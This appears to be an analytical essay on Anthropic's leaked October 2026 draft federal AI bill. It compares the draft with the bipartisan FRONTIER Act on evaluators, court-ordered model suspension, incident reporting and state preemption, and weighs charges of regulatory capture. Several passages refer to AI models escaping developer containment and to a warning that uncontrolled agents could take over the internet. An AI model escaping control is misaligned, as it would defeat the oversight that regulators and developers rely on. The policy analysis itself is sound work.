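The dispute about influence depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators. A lab that wanted an honest check should be willing to let a public body appoint them, guarantee their right to publish, and prevent the lab from ending their access. If a lab supported outside testing only while it kept control over appointments, publication and access, that would be good evidence for Karpf and Gomez's charge.

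A law has to spell out details that public statements rarely include, so Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, shows what one lab asked for when it wrote the rules itself.

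## Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026

Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text in Congress, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Anthropic had long said it wanted strong rules for frontier models, and outsiders could now compare that message with the legal wording the company had been giving legislators in private. They could also compare the draft with a bill that members of both parties had already introduced.

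### The FRONTIER Act

The bill began as a much larger discussion draft, 269 pages long, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. That draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The White House had wanted preemption, a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject, since at least the previous autumn. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reports that a draft order leaked in November 2025 attributed laws like California's SB 53 to a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought the Obernolte-Trahan draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping (Bullock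 (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

On 23 July three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the core of that draft as the FRONTIER Act (Rep. Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). They had narrowed its preemption of state law to public disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but the bill would still override the main parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In September it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

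Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's duties grow with its size. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, describes three tiers of duties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and have it audited every year. The top tier, roughly five companies, must also hire a federally licensed verification organisation.

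According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the auditor certifies that a lab follows its own framework, while the verification organisation judges whether the framework would be good enough if followed. That judgement addresses a weakness of SB 53, under which a company can comply by writing a vague framework and following it.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover models that a lab uses only internally. A first order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and a company that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day. The Canary Institute pointed out several gaps in the bill, including that it had no whistleblower protection, no funding, and no power to demand documents after an accident.

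### The calls to slow down

Anthropic had published its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in June, calling for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, security programmes and regular risk reports. The company wrote that Congress should preempt state law only if the federal law was "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today", and then only in a "surgical" way, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

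After the summer's accidents, Amodei wanted further measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he warned that AI agents outside human control might take over the internet within six months. He proposed coordination between labs, which Sacks called a cartel; resident evaluators, which Karpf doubted; and agreements between governments.

Three days later Amodei appeared at a conference with Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Chen Yuli (2026) reports in the Chinese outlet Huxiu that Altman seemed to agree with Amodei but criticised companies that would slow down only if their rivals did. Huang called the choice between speed and safety a false one. According to Axios, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also backed Amodei's call to slow down, though their support commits their companies to very little until someone writes the rules.

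Anthropic last edited its draft bill on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay. The draft included none of his new proposals for slowing development.

### What Anthropic drafted

The draft was unfinished. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, read all 37 pages and found an empty findings section, three options for the title, and blanks or brackets in place of the penalties and some time limits. The draft did not name Anthropic.

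| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that makes a model "frontier" | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Register with the department and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court in Washington, if the department asks |
| First suspension | 45 days | 45 days |
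| Danger that justifies stopping a model | 50 or so deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| State rules overridden | Disclosure, outside audits, incident reporting | The same, plus orders suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes |

Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. In one of the harshest reviews of the draft, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) praised its provisions on the labs' security and on two dangers that had become more pressing since July, models escaping containment and AI that automates AI research. The FRONTIER Act requires a lab to report that it has lost control of a model, but Hashim thought Anthropic's draft dealt better with loss of control itself.

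### Evaluators without licences

Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would assess the largest labs' models every 180 days, twice as often as Illinois requires audits. The evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. A lab could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

But the department could not decide who was competent to do the work. Bullock expected auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Aidan Gomez of Cohere saw the same conflict of interest in credit-rating firms. Those firms also illustrate a danger in the FRONTIER Act's approach, since an official licence can protect a few favoured firms from competition. That bill's sponsors tried to guard against this by having Congress's auditors report every year on whether the audit industry was still independent.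 Neither bill would have a public body assign evaluators to labs.

Anthropic's draft would also have kept the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. But when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, it argued that regulators should be free to revise the rules as the technology changed. Under the draft, only Congress could have tightened the rules, because the states would have lost the power to do so. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argued in Transformer that a law overriding many state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve. That seems right, especially since Anthropic expected AI to start speeding up its own development within a year or so.

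### A judge's permission to stop a model

The power to block a model drew the fiercest criticism. To get an order, the Commerce Department would have had to show a court that the danger was foreseeable, imminent and large enough, and that it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have had to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use.

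Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino compared the procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He said that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" because officials could abuse the power to halt a model, but that the standard should not be so high that officials could never use the power. The draft also left export controls and other national security powers in place.

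Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take a model down and let the company challenge the order in court afterwards. He also pointed out that the lab would choose the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the lab. The department would therefore have to build its case on evidence from someone the lab had hired, in front of a judge who owed it no deference.

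After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had good reasons to want a judge involved. A Commerce Secretary who can suspend a model by signing a finding can also threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety. The FRONTIER Act provides for a quick hearing at which the government must prove its case, but by then a company might have been without its main product for weeks.

But the fear of abuse does not explain the rest of the wording. A judge told to weigh the harm on both sides would protect a lab from a vindictive official just as well as one told to weigh only the harm an order would cause.

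The complaint about how much danger the bill requires is weaker. Chen argues that no publicly known AI accident has reached the threshold, but the test concerns what a model might do, so the limited damage from past accidents does not show that the department could never meet the threshold. The FRONTIER Act sets almost the same one. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the figures from California law, and he thought it was probably time to reconsider them.

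### State power over models

The two bills' preemption provisions are mostly the same. Both would end state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports but leave the states free to protect children. Both would also make the Commerce Department the only federal body that could stop a frontier model because of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on those grounds. Calvin concluded that courts would probably find it harder to block or restrict a frontier model than under existing law. California sued OpenAI under older, general laws a month after the leak. Had Anthropic's draft been law, for example, OpenAI could have argued that part of any order the state won amounted to a suspension over catastrophic risk, which only the federal court in Washington could grant. Cimino stressed that the draft preserved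 the states' common law on liability, but that law mostly helps people after they have been harmed.

Cimino conceded more on preemption than on any other point. He said Anthropic would rewrite the wording to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down. One reason for including preemption, he said, was that some members of Congress were unwilling to pass any AI law that did not limit state regulation. Mowshowitz answered that Anthropic had said preemption was acceptable only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that this draft did not provide one.

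### Which charge the text fits

Other critics thought the bill suited the largest companies too well. Chen argues that established labs could adapt to the rules at the lowest cost, while a latecomer would face outrageously high costs to enter the market. Sacks had made the same claim about rivals' costs against Anthropic a year earlier.

The draft does not fit that claim well. Its main duties fall on companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and Chen concedes that this threshold would probably catch only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. A newcomer would face those duties only after it had become very large. The FRONTIER Act makes a developer hire an annual auditor at $50 million in revenue, if it also spends enough on AI. A company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would have had more reason to support the FRONTIER Act. It would also have wanted evaluators to be scarce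 and expensive, but Anthropic's draft would have made them plentiful and probably cheap.

The security and containment duties come closest to supporting the charge. Anthropic already protects its model weights by limiting how much data can leave its systems, and the rules on automated research resemble a threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A rival with weaker security would have had to do more to comply. But the duties would have burdened large rivals such as xAI and Meta most, and the public has good reason to want those companies to protect their models.

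The text fits a different charge much better, that Anthropic wanted to limit the government's power over companies like itself. The deference clause, the one-sided list of harms, the ban on new standards and the limits on state courts all make it harder for public authorities to act against a frontier lab. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company focused on protecting itself after a capricious government had targeted it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. The protections would also have covered Anthropic's competitors, which is another reason to doubt that Anthropic wrote the bill to hurt them.

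Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He added that Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. A defender could therefore call the draft a realistic compromise, and political realism might explain the preemption. But it doesn't explain why a lab that wanted strong rules would open with weaker provisions on evaluators and emergency powers than the FRONTIER Act, which three House Republicans had already sponsored. That bill included licensed evaluators and a direct power to suspend models, so Anthropic was offering Congress less than some members of the more sceptical party had publicly accepted.

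It is harder to tell whether Anthropic hoped to prevent stricter laws. Hashim argued that passing the draft could close off stronger regulation just as the public had become receptive to it, and the draft's fixed rules would very likely have had that effect. But that doesn't prove Anthropic intended it, since a lab that feared arbitrary decisions by officials might have written the same clauses without thinking much about later laws.

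### What the other labs sought

In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that called for evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a link between compliance and government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that these requirements relied on testing methods and other groundwork that did not yet exist. Without them, the institute argued, policymakers would struggle to implement the framework as written. Anthropic's draft bill attracted more anger than the blueprint, partly because it settled details that the blueprint left open, such as who bears the burden of proof.

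Meta's position is harder to document. TensorFeed, an AI news site, reports that on 28 May the White House withdrew an executive order on federal review of new models, hours before Trump was due to sign it, after calls from Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Five days later Trump signed the voluntary scheme instead, with a review of up to 30 days rather than the expected 90. The sequence suggests that the callers wanted a weaker order, but it doesn't show what Zuckerberg asked for. A request for a weaker order would fit Meta's refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

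Google is the least visible of the large labs in this debate. It opposed SB 1047 and signed the EU's Code, while Hassabis supported slowing down in general terms. As the difference between Google's lobbying and Hassabis's statements shows, a lab's leader and its parent company may want different things from Congress.

In October, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026), which relayed a report by Punchbowl. Anthropic may have been resisting strict rules or holding out for stricter ones, but people outside the talks can't tell which without knowing the terms of the deal.

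### From the November plan to December

On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a much stricter law than the October draft. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the labs with about the same access as employees. It would also let the government block dangerous work and make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

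The waiting period fits the charge of burdening rivals less well than the bill's other proposals do. It would delay the labs whose models contribute most to AI research, and Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier that the pace of its AI progress had doubled. A slower competitor would lose less time and might catch up.

Anthropic's proposals met with a "chilly reception", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He had made the same accusation when Anthropic supported SB 53, a far lighter law, so his objection seems to depend little on what the company proposes.

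Critics who wanted stricter rules were still angry about the draft. Replying to one of them in early December, Amodei admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the text as what looked like a complete bill and that its preemption clauses were too broad (凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026)). He denied that the company had given up on strict regulation, promised that it would support the measures in his November essay, and said he would work on state and federal legislation himself.

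He also said that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. Illinois could then keep its annual audits and California could strengthen SB 53, both of which the October draft would have prevented. This position may work against Anthropic's interests, since a company that operates nationwide would normally prefer one set of rules, and Cimino had said that some members of Congress would not vote for a law that left states free to set their own. The best test of Amodei's promise would come if Congress neared passage of a bill with broad preemption, because Anthropic would then have to choose between a uniform federal law and the minimum standard he described.
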